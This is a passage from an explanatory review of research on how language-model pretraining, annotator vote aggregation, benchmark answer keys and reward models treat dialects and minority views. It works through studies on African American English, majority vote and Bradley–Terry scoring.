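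The way a tokenizer splits a user's text does not explain most of the accuracy gap. The tokenizer could still have contributed during pretraining, because these models learned from ordinary tokens and feeding them characters afterwards does not undo that.

### Predicting the next token

The pretraining penalty, −log *p*, is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 1.61 nats for a token with a probability of 20% and 2.17 nats for one with a probability of 11.4%, a difference of 0.56.

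*The Dialect Tax* compared African American and Standard American English versions of 1,200 reasoning problems, using nine models that had been through pretraining only. All nine assigned lower probabilities to the African American English versions, with gaps in log probability from 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token. The mean gap was 0.56, which means that the typical probability of a token in the African American English version was about 57% of that in the standard version.

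Memorisation could explain some of this. The standard problems come from published benchmarks, which the models may have seen in training, while the dialect versions are newer. But memorisation is unlikely to explain the results for tweets, because the dialect tweets are the originals and people rewrote them in the standard dialect later. The originals still had 2.9 times the perplexity of the rewrites.

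In an independent comparison, Nayeem and Rafiei changed only the regional form in each sentence and kept only pairs whose two versions had the same number of tokens. All ten models they tested gave the British version a higher loss per token than the American one. Since the token counts were equal, splitting British forms into more tokens can't explain the difference.

Even an ideal model would assign a lower probability to "my brother be" than to "my brother is", so a higher loss on dialect text is not necessarily a defect. An ideal model should adapt after several sentences in the dialect, but the average loss over whole problems does not show how well real models adapt.

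Researchers found differences between groups before these dialect comparisons. *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared 17 models with 307 people who filled in the last word of sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___." People's most common answer was "cry", while the models' suggestions included "bark".

The researchers divided the participants into 16 groups by age, gender, education and race. Overall, the models' predictions matched the answers of young non-white men least well. But only 47 participants were non-white, and some groups had only two to four members. The study also tested models that are now very old, such as BERT and GPT-2, so it is mainly of historical interest.

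### What the gradients show

The most striking result in *The Dialect Tax* concerns gradients. A gradient has one number for each model parameter, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so a text's gradient shows how the model would change if it learned from that text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients align, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

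If two versions of a problem teach a model the same thing, their gradients should be similar. The average similarity was 0.35 for matched problems in African American English and standard English, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. On average across models and tasks, the matched pairs were 2.64 standard deviations below the mean for unrelated pairs. The paper concludes that the same content in African American English is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard-English documents.

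The measurements don't establish this. The unrelated problems share a dialect, a formal style and often a format, such as multiple choice or numbered steps. All of this could make their gradients similar. A fairer baseline would be unrelated problems in *different* dialects. If their similarity were, say, 0.2, the matched pairs' 0.35 would show that the model learns something in common from the two versions.

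A low similarity also means that two updates differ, not that one text is harder to learn from. A model that needs to learn "be working" *should* change in ways that the standard version would not produce. The study's own comparisons with artificially altered text support this reading:

| Compared with the standard version | Gradient similarity | Perplexity relative to the standard version |
|---|---|---|
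| Unrelated standard-English problem | 0.57 | – |
| 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Extra characters inserted (5% rate) | 0.47 | 1.58 |
| 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 | 2.06 |
| African American English | 0.35 | 1.65 |
| Random capitals | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Alternating capitals | 0.29 | 0.92 |

Alternating capitals don't change a text's meaning and make each token slightly easier to predict, but they give the lowest gradient similarity. Gradient similarity therefore seems to respond strongly to a text's appearance, and it is a poor guide to difficulty. It also had almost no correlation with whether a model could solve a problem. The average was 0.348 for problems the model got right in both dialects and 0.354 for the others.

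### When the accuracy gap arises

The drop in accuracy is clearly a failure, however the gradients are interpreted. Models in *The Dialect Tax* scored on average 3.09 percentage points lower on problems in African American English, while character noise and machine translation into other languages lowered accuracy by only 0.04 to 1.23 points.

The study also tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Overall accuracy was lower for the dialect in all 16 cases, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in standard English and 88.0% in the dialect, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 55.9% and 50.2%. The gap did not appear in every task. One Qwen model solved 74.7% of planning problems in the dialect and 68.9% in standard English.

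Character noise made text about as hard to predict as the dialect did but reduced accuracy less, so difficulty in predicting the words can't fully explain the dialect's effect. A model may misread a dialect construction, whereas a typo usually leaves the standard grammar recognisable. Some rewrites may also have made a problem less clear, although a text-similarity model rated the pairs of tweets and sentences it compared as close in meaning.

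It is still unknown when in training the gap arises. The loss and gradient measurements come from models that had only been pretrained, but the accuracy results come from models trained further to follow instructions. That later training, including the use of reward models, could have widened or narrowed the gap. The study didn't train any models, so it can't show which happened.

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different filters or different amounts of dialect text, then compare their accuracy after each stage. Extra examples made little difference for some groups in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, and the same might be true of more dialect text.

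## How labels and answer keys turn disagreement into one right answer

Developers usually ask several annotators to label each item, in case one is careless or unusual. They can combine the judgments using any of several aggregation rules.

Suppose five annotators rate the writing quality of the blog sentence about the brother who "be working late" on a scale from 1 to 5. The two who speak African American English give it a 4 and a 5, and the other three give it 1, 1 and 2.

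If developers use majority vote, they take the most common rating, which is 1. If they average the ratings, they get 2.6, which rounds to 3, a rating nobody gave. If they require full consensus, they keep only items on which everyone agrees, so they discard this sentence. They can also pick one rating at random or keep all five.

One way to keep all five ratings is to treat each as a separate training example. Another is to give the model the whole distribution as its target, called a soft label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) gives the example of a comment that two of three annotators call sexist, which makes its soft label two-thirds sexist.

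Majority vote became the default largely by convention. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, explains that standard training compares each prediction with one correct answer, and that annotation platforms developed around single labels. Training on the whole distribution of annotators' labels takes only a one-line code change.

### The arithmetic of majority vote

Now take a yes-or-no question to which 20% of potential annotators would answer yes. If developers draw five annotators at random, "yes" wins when three, four or five of them say it:

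10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058

If one person in five would answer "yes", a majority vote among five randomly chosen annotators makes "yes" the label about 5.8% of the time. At least one of the five says yes on 67% of items, so developers usually have a record of the view before they discard it. Hiring more annotators makes this worse, since "yes" wins 10.4% of the time with three annotators and 1.2% with eleven.

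| Rule | Label for the blog sentence | How often the 20% view appears in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 5.8% |
| Averaging | 3 | 20% on average, or 5.8% after rounding to yes or no |
| Full consensus | none | 0.1% of the items that remain |
| One rating at random | 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 20% |
| Every rating | 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 20% |

If nothing in the items predicts the answer, a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss will give "yes" a probability of 20% when developers keep every rating and 5.8% when they use majority votes.

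The calculation assumes that the annotators answer independently and that the same 20% applies to every item. A real minority probably agrees with everyone else about most items, so the labels as a whole may look fine to its members. Their answers are lost on the items where they disagree with the majority, such as posts in their own dialect.

### What toxicity and safety labels leave out

Researchers have raised concerns about toxicity labels for African American English since at least 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues published a paper on racial bias in hate speech detection. Sirotkina cites the paper as evidence that hate speech judgments depend on who the annotators are.

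*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where annotators disagree in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed about 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three considered the post harmful but split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

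A classifier trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the disputed ones. Soft labels did not significantly change accuracy. A version with a separate output for each annotator did slightly worse on the disputed posts.

These accuracy figures are weak evidence against majority vote because the test itself used majority labels, so a model that agreed with the outvoted annotator was marked wrong. Three different crowdworkers might also have reversed many of the two-to-one labels, which no training method could predict. The confidence results are stronger evidence. A model trained only on the winning labels has no way to learn which votes were close, and when the majority-label model misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 65% for the soft-label model.

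Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find the implicit rules behind people's safety judgments. They used the DICES dataset, in which 123 people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe in each of 350 conversations. A language model first marked which concepts each conversation contained, such as a false claim or a change of subject. The researchers then fitted rules of the form "unsafe if it contains A and B" to the majority vote within each demographic group, and compared them with the rules for the overall majority.

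One rule matched the ratings of millennials but not those of older raters. It marked a conversation as unsafe if the user presented a false claim as true and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject. In one such conversation, the user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. For most groups, the rules identified some conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A model trained on majority labels would not learn that anyone objected to those conversations.

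With 350 conversations, the method may base a rule on only a few examples. The rules only give reasons for calling something unsafe, so they can't show where a group is more permissive than the majority. Each group's labels came from a vote within the group, so they omit minority views within that group.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and concluded that majority vote is a major source of discrimination. One study it cites found that changing who was on a panel changed 14% of toxicity classifications. Another found that 42% of experiments had dropped minority groups before the analysis because the groups had too few members, a problem that a different voting rule would not fix. The review argues against a single ground truth but doesn't estimate how much majority vote changes trained models.

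### An experiment with five rules

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025). Each person read five prompts about gender, each with a model's response, and rated every response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The 1,761 prompt–response pairs had about three raters each, and the raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

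Men tended to rate the responses as less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than White participants did. Ali and colleagues describe these differences as 18% and 44%, but the figures are differences in odds, not in the ratings themselves. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the outputs. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. (The paper's detailed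 results give 4.9, 4.6 and 3.5 points.)

They also trained the models on everyone's toxicity ratings, using five different aggregation rules. The paper doesn't report how many examples each rule left, but its other figures imply these numbers of labels:

| Rule | Fall in toxicity score (scale from 0 to 1) | Toxicity labels left |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 | 5,475 |
| Averaging | 0.229 | 1,761 |
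| Majority vote | 0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rating at random | 0.146 | 1,761 |
| Full consensus | 0.039 | about 260 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. It also left three times as many labels, so this comparison alone can't show that the dissenting ratings helped. The comparison between averaging and majority vote is fairer because both leave one label per pair. Averaging did much better, and nearly as well as keeping every rating. The number of labels therefore probably explains little of majority vote's poor result. (It could still explain some of it, because the training method learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and the rules may have produced different numbers of usable pairs.)

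Majority vote was hardly better than picking a rating at random. With about three raters and five possible ratings, often no rating has a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Averaging also preserves some information about how strongly people feel. If three people rate a response 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity, majority vote gives 2 and averaging gives 3. A related experiment also suggests that this information helps. When the researchers converted the five-point ratings to yes or no, toxicity fell by 0.198 instead of 0.242, though they also dropped the neutral ratings, which again left less data.

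Full consensus left about a seventh as many labels as majority vote, so its result may mostly be due to a lack of data. Training on 260 randomly chosen pairs with averaged ratings would be a useful control. If toxicity still fell by much more than 0.039, the problem would be which pairs consensus keeps.

Using GPT-4o-mini as the scorer also limits what the results mean. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time, but the check covered only 50 responses. A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini gave each output a single score based on its own standard of toxicity, even though the human raters disagreed about most responses. The experiment therefore shows which rule moves models furthest towards text that GPT-4o-mini scores as harmless, which may not be the rule that produces the text women, or Black participants, would find least toxic.

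The group results have the same problem. Models tuned on Black participants' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, but perhaps only because GPT-4o-mini's scoring is closer to how White participants judge it. Asking the original groups to rate the new outputs would settle this.

### When the dissenter is careless, or knows more

The argument so far assumes that a dissenting rating expresses a view. If the rating is a mistake, majority vote usually removes it, as developers want. If each of five annotators independently gets an item wrong 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 5.8% of the time. This is the same calculation as before, and developers can't tell from it whether the 20% is a minority opinion or an error rate.

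Some disagreement is certainly error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same content more than once. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version. These cases are extreme, but in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

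When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. Consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the effects of inconsistency don't simply average out. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because someone who rates every dangerous prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Some of the changed verdicts may be too, since removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes.

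Oesterling and colleagues found a different kind of error. Some DICES raters judged the whole conversation, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's replies. If the user said something vile and the chatbot politely declined to help, these raters called the conversation unsafe. Keeping their ratings would preserve a misunderstanding of the task.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that carelessness doesn't explain the disagreements in HateXplain. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words that justified their labels. When two of them split between "hate speech" and "offensive", their highlights overlapped about as much as when they chose the same label (59% and 57%). They apparently noticed the same words but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hate speech. The overlap makes misreading less likely, but someone who highlighted an obvious slur and then clicked a label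 carelessly would produce the same data.

People within the same population can also sincerely disagree. HateXplain contains no information about its annotators' backgrounds, but Ali and colleagues have this information for theirs, and they found plenty of disagreement within groups. Agreement about toxicity within each group they compared was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Giving each group one vote would therefore still discard many people's views.

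Carelessness is not a good reason to dismiss a group's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits and political views explained almost none of the differences in annotators' consistency. Developers can therefore check by asking people the same question again later, in different words. If members of a group keep giving one answer and other people keep giving another, the disagreement probably reflects a difference in standards.

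Sometimes the annotator who disagrees knows more than the others. Suppose five annotators must decide whether "I have reminded the vendors severally" can mean that the writer sent several reminders. The only Nigerian says yes, and the other four say no. Majority vote gives the wrong answer, but keeping every rating isn't much better, because four of the five labels are still wrong. Sirotkina recommends giving more weight to accurate annotators when a question has a verifiable answer, and keeping the full distribution of labels when disagreement follows people's identities. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled it more accurately than paid crowdworkers.

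Finding those people means deciding who belongs to the population. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and asked three native speakers of each dialect which ones were sexist. In a first pilot, they recruited anyone who lived in the relevant country, and some participants' labels differed markedly from the rest. They then also required annotators to be citizens born in that country. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it excluded some residents' judgments before any vote.

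The study also found that training on soft labels, which preserve disagreement, brought models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model that the researchers tested without any such training, too often labelled religious advice about modesty as sexist, even when they gave it the annotators' definition of sexism.

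### Answer keys that assume one country

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, come with an answer key. Whoever writes the key decides which answers count as correct, usually without putting the answers to a vote.

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of its questions. By their judgment, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Where cultural knowledge was necessary, it was Western in 86.5% of cases, and 73.9% of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. (The researchers settled these labels by majority vote too, and the annotators disagreed most about the subject called Moral Scenarios.)

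Many of these questions, such as the date of an American election, have the same answer everywhere, so the bias is in the choice of topics and not in the answer key. Moral Scenarios is less straightforward, because its instructions ask for judgments by "moral standards in the US". Its key may be right for the question as written, but a high score on a Swahili translation doesn't show that a model knows what Swahili speakers consider wrong.

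A key can also be wrong for most of the world if the question doesn't name a country. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of "Which grades are primary school?" *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) calls such questions region-conditional and lists legal ages, tax thresholds and speed limits as typical subjects. If the key has only the American answer, a model that answers correctly for Nigeria loses a mark. Developers who try to raise their score will then push the model towards American answers. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests for the resulting bias by naming another country in the question and checking whether the model still mentions the American answer.

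The choice of questions can also change which model looks best. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models and found an average of 5.7 changes in rank between the full sample and the culture-specific questions, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. Some of this difference is unavoidable because the other questions make up 72% of the full sample and so have more influence on its ranking.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Gold vs. Translation*, testing 29 models on translated MMLU and on tests written locally in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement with translated MMLU, where 1 means the two tests rank the models identically, reached 0.89 for local exams covering much the same school subjects, but was only 0.51 for a test about Swedish people and events. Once the researchers controlled for a model's size and general ability in Swedish, its translated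 MMLU score did not significantly help predict its score on the Swedish facts test. That test was the only one with open-ended answers, which may explain part of the result.

Adding questions about more countries doesn't necessarily reduce a benchmark's population bias. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 factual questions, requires every question to have a single, indisputable answer. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 117 of its 128 questions about Colombia ask when a municipality was founded, and they traced those 117 to one contributor. Questions about the rest of the Global South make up 5.41% of the benchmark.

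Some newer benchmarks that use local questions or answers differ in how they treat disagreement. *MSQA* (2026) has 1,064 locally sourced questions in 11 language groups, each with a single verifiable answer. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) recognises that many questions about culture have several correct answers, and it let native annotators mark a question as having no clear answer. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asks about everyday customs in five regions of India. Its grading instructions tell the judge, a language model, to mark an answer that matches the key as only partially correct if it adds regional variations that are not in the key, even if they are accurate.

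## How reward models learn whose preferences count

Preference training has no answer key, so a reward model learns what counts as a good response from annotators' choices. A standard reward model gives each response a single score, regardless of who is asking, so when annotators disagree, that score has to combine their choices. The formula that connects scores to choices determines the rule for combining them, and developers may never have thought of it as a rule about whose preferences count.

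### From choices to scores

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If two responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that an annotator chooses A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first response leads by 1, and 88% when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the predicted probability of the choice the annotator actually made.

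The formula fits best if all annotators have the same taste and sometimes make mistakes. But as with majority votes, the pooled data can't show whether a 20% share of choices for "severally" comes from those mistakes or from annotators in Lagos who always choose it.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They show that with unlimited data, if annotators compare every pair equally often and each response can have any score, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives.

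*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best-fitting scores rank responses by their actual average win rates. If a response wins more often than its score predicts, a small increase in its score reduces the penalty, so at the best fit every response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings must match.

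### How a majority's first choice can lose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the result with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

If each person compares every pair once, red wins seven comparisons (five against green and two against blue). Blue wins six (three against each of the others), and green wins two. Red therefore gets the highest score, although blue is the first choice of three of the five people.

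Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices gives scores of about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The scores get each colour's total right by getting every single pair wrong:

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tried this with a real model. They simulated 2,048 choices by people with these preferences, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train Gemma 2, a small Google language model, to name a favourite colour. Gemma 2 learned to answer "red" almost every time. When they removed green from the options, it learned to answer "blue", although nobody's opinion of red and blue had changed.

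With a language model, the options are the responses developers generated for annotators to compare. If developers draw both responses in each pair at random from the same pool, red beats blue whenever green makes up more than a fifth of the pool. The share of a response that is nobody's first choice can therefore determine which of two responses wins when people disagree about them. Halpern and colleagues point out that generated responses often include many paraphrases of one answer, so the pool's make-up can be quite arbitrary.

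### Neither majority rule nor protection for minorities

In the colour example, the minority gets its first choice, red, only because everyone else ranks it second. With two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, so 51% of annotators outvote the other 49%.

With more options, Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues note that critics object that this can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. A memo with "severally" and "rub minds" in it might lose to one that no annotator objects to, even if many Nigerian annotators like it best.

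The scores also don't reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions, with mostly high-income users who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points of benefit from the information, while everyone else loses 1 point, including it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But four out of five choices favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give a lower score to answers that include it.

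If users could report their benefit in points, a model trained on those reports with squared error would learn the average benefit, which reflects how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because some people with extreme preferences want things that are bad for others.

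Annotators can also gain by lying. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red would win only four comparisons and green five, so blue would come first with six.

Developers can change the result without changing the formula. Many take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores, a step that looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Blue beats both red and green, so it now wins, which reverses the outcome and gives two people out of five the colour they like least.

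The Borda result is an idealisation. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that it may fail if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. A real reward model also uses one neural network to score responses to many different requests, so what it learns from one request affects its scores for others. If a request contains clues about who wrote it, the network may learn to use them, so that part of the context is no longer hidden.

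In practice, reward models seem to obscure disagreement even more than the theory requires. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) found that annotators made conflicting choices on 39% of response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. In samples of these pairs, more than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, formatting or an unclear request. Yet reward models scored the two responses in disputed pairs about as far apart as those in pairs where annotators agreed. One model, which the researchers trained on majority labels to predict ratings from 1 to 5, put the responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

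Majority labels could explain that example, because they leave out dissent, but they don't explain why Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in reward models they had trained on every annotator's choice. Those models should have learned to score the preferred response only slightly higher when annotators disagreed.

### Whose opinions score well

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the answers that 60 American demographic groups gave to 493 survey questions. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. The study then turned the scores into percentages and measured how close these were to each group's answers.

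The models differed a lot in how well they matched people overall, but they mostly matched the same groups best. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups and almost zero for citizenship. The best-matched groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Reward models may seem to match these groups without favouring their opinions. If a model's scores for the possible answers are close together, the percentages come out nearly equal, and the model will seem to match any group whose members are evenly divided. Comparing each group with a fake reward model that gives every answer the same score would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

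Telling the reward models which group to answer for hardly improved how well they matched that group, and most did at least as well without the instruction. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might respond better to such instructions.

### African American English

Two studies examined how reward models treat African American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 requests from a standard test, each with a better and a worse response. The texts were mostly in Standard American English, so the researchers used software to rewrite the requests and responses in the dialect. The software follows fixed rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. Students who spoke the dialect rated texts rewritten with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

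A reward model is accurate if it gives the better response the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the dialect versions, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, the better response to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" was a refusal, and the reward model scored it higher. When the request became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model gave a higher score to a response that gave a PIN.

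If rewriting preserves the meaning, the better response should stay better, so the lower accuracy is a failure by anyone's standard. It is less certain how much of the drop is due to dialect, because the study didn't test equally unnatural changes unrelated to dialect, such as random misspellings, which might also have lowered accuracy.

Mire and colleagues then tested whether reward models prefer one dialect. They compared the scores for matched texts, using both the software's rewrites and 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions. In another test, they kept the request the same and changed only the dialect of the reply. The effect sizes below are average score differences relative to the variation in scores, and positive values mean standard English scored higher.

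| Comparison | Source of the dialect text | Models that favour standard English | Models that favour the dialect | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched texts | Software | 17 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Matched texts | People | 6 | 9 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replies to a dialect request | Software | 17 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Replies to a standard request | Software | 17 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

(The other two models had no significant preference on the human-written pairs.)

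The human-written pairs were mostly tweets, which are unlike a chatbot's replies and had to be scored without any request, so the researchers relied mainly on the pairs made by software. But the software altered text that was originally in standard English, while people rewrote tweets that were originally in dialect. A reward model that scored originals higher than altered copies would therefore favour standard English in the software's pairs and dialect in most of the human-written ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because six models scored the standard rewrites of the tweets higher, but it could account for much of the difference in results.

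The replies are better evidence of what a language model would learn, since preference training also compares replies to the same request. All 17 reward models scored a standard English reply higher than a dialect one, even when the request was in the dialect. A language model trained with one of them would probably learn to answer dialect speakers in standard English. The preference was somewhat weaker after a dialect request in 13 of the 17, so most of the models may have slightly rewarded replies that matched the user's dialect.

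Some users may want replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role if it used the dialect instead of standard English. But Mire and colleagues found little of the dialect in the datasets that developers use to train reward models, so the models don't reflect a decision by these speakers.

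### Why the preference changes with the task

*The Dialect Tax* tested ten reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each scored correct answers to reasoning problems twice, once with the problem in standard English and once with it in African American English. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores on average, but which version scored higher depended on the kind of problem. Averaged over the reward models, scores were 0.43 higher with standard English for algorithm problems, but higher with African American English for logic problems (by 0.08) and planning problems (by 0.14). Scores for mathematics problems did not differ significantly. All the effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

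These differences are hard to interpret because they compare scores for the same answer to different requests, while Bradley–Terry training compares only responses to the same request. If a reward model added 5 points to every response to one request, its training loss would not change. A gap between scores for two different requests may therefore be an accident of training that would have no effect on which reply a language model learns to give.

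The study also tested single words and word fragments (tokens). Some appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each reward model scored them as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The dialect tokens scored 0.55 points higher on average than the standard ones.

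This is evidence against the simple explanation that reward models have learned to mark down dialect words wherever they appear. It isn't evidence that they favor the dialect, because the two lists also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question. A fairer test would use pairs that differ only in dialect, such as "lil" and "little".

The two studies show that reward models treat dialects differently, but they don't establish a general penalty for African American English. The preference changes with the task, the source of the text, and whether the dialect appears in the request or the reply. The evidence for a penalty is strongest for replies, where all 17 models agreed, but software produced the dialect in those replies. Testing replies written by speakers of the dialect, with the request held constant, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Neither study trained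 a language model with the rewards, so the effect of these preferences on what users receive is also inferred.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model learns its standard from pretraining as well as from annotators. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and train it further on people's choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the starting model still affects the scores after this further training.

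Researchers asked ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement for the Llama group.

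The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words. To rule out differences in later training as the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and the same set of roughly 77,000 human preferences. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

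More data narrowed the gap between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, and about 100,000 preferences from a different dataset removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that much training. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That group used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

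Two developers could therefore collect the same choices from the same annotators and end up with different standards. Recruiting more representative annotators would not fully solve this, at least with the amounts of data in these experiments.

The experiments used one-word answers and measured values that don't belong to particular populations, so they don't show that Llama represents one country and Gemma another. It is also unclear whether a dialect preference carries over from the base model to the reward model in the same way. Base models predict African American English less accurately, so a reward model might start with a bias against it. In *The Dialect Tax*, the average score difference for one 8-billion-parameter Llama was 0.41 in favour of standard English with the base version, but 0.19 in favour of the dialect after instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). The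 starting model may well matter for dialect too, but pretraining alone does not determine which dialect is preferred.

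## How post-training narrows outputs towards the most typical answer

Reward models are part of post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Post-training can change the probabilities a model learned in pretraining, such as the 70% for "several times", 29% for "repeatedly" and 1% for "severally" in the memo example. Making likely outputs more likely and rare ones rarer is called sharpening. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives the same one or two answers to a request that has many good ones.

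### A preference for familiar text

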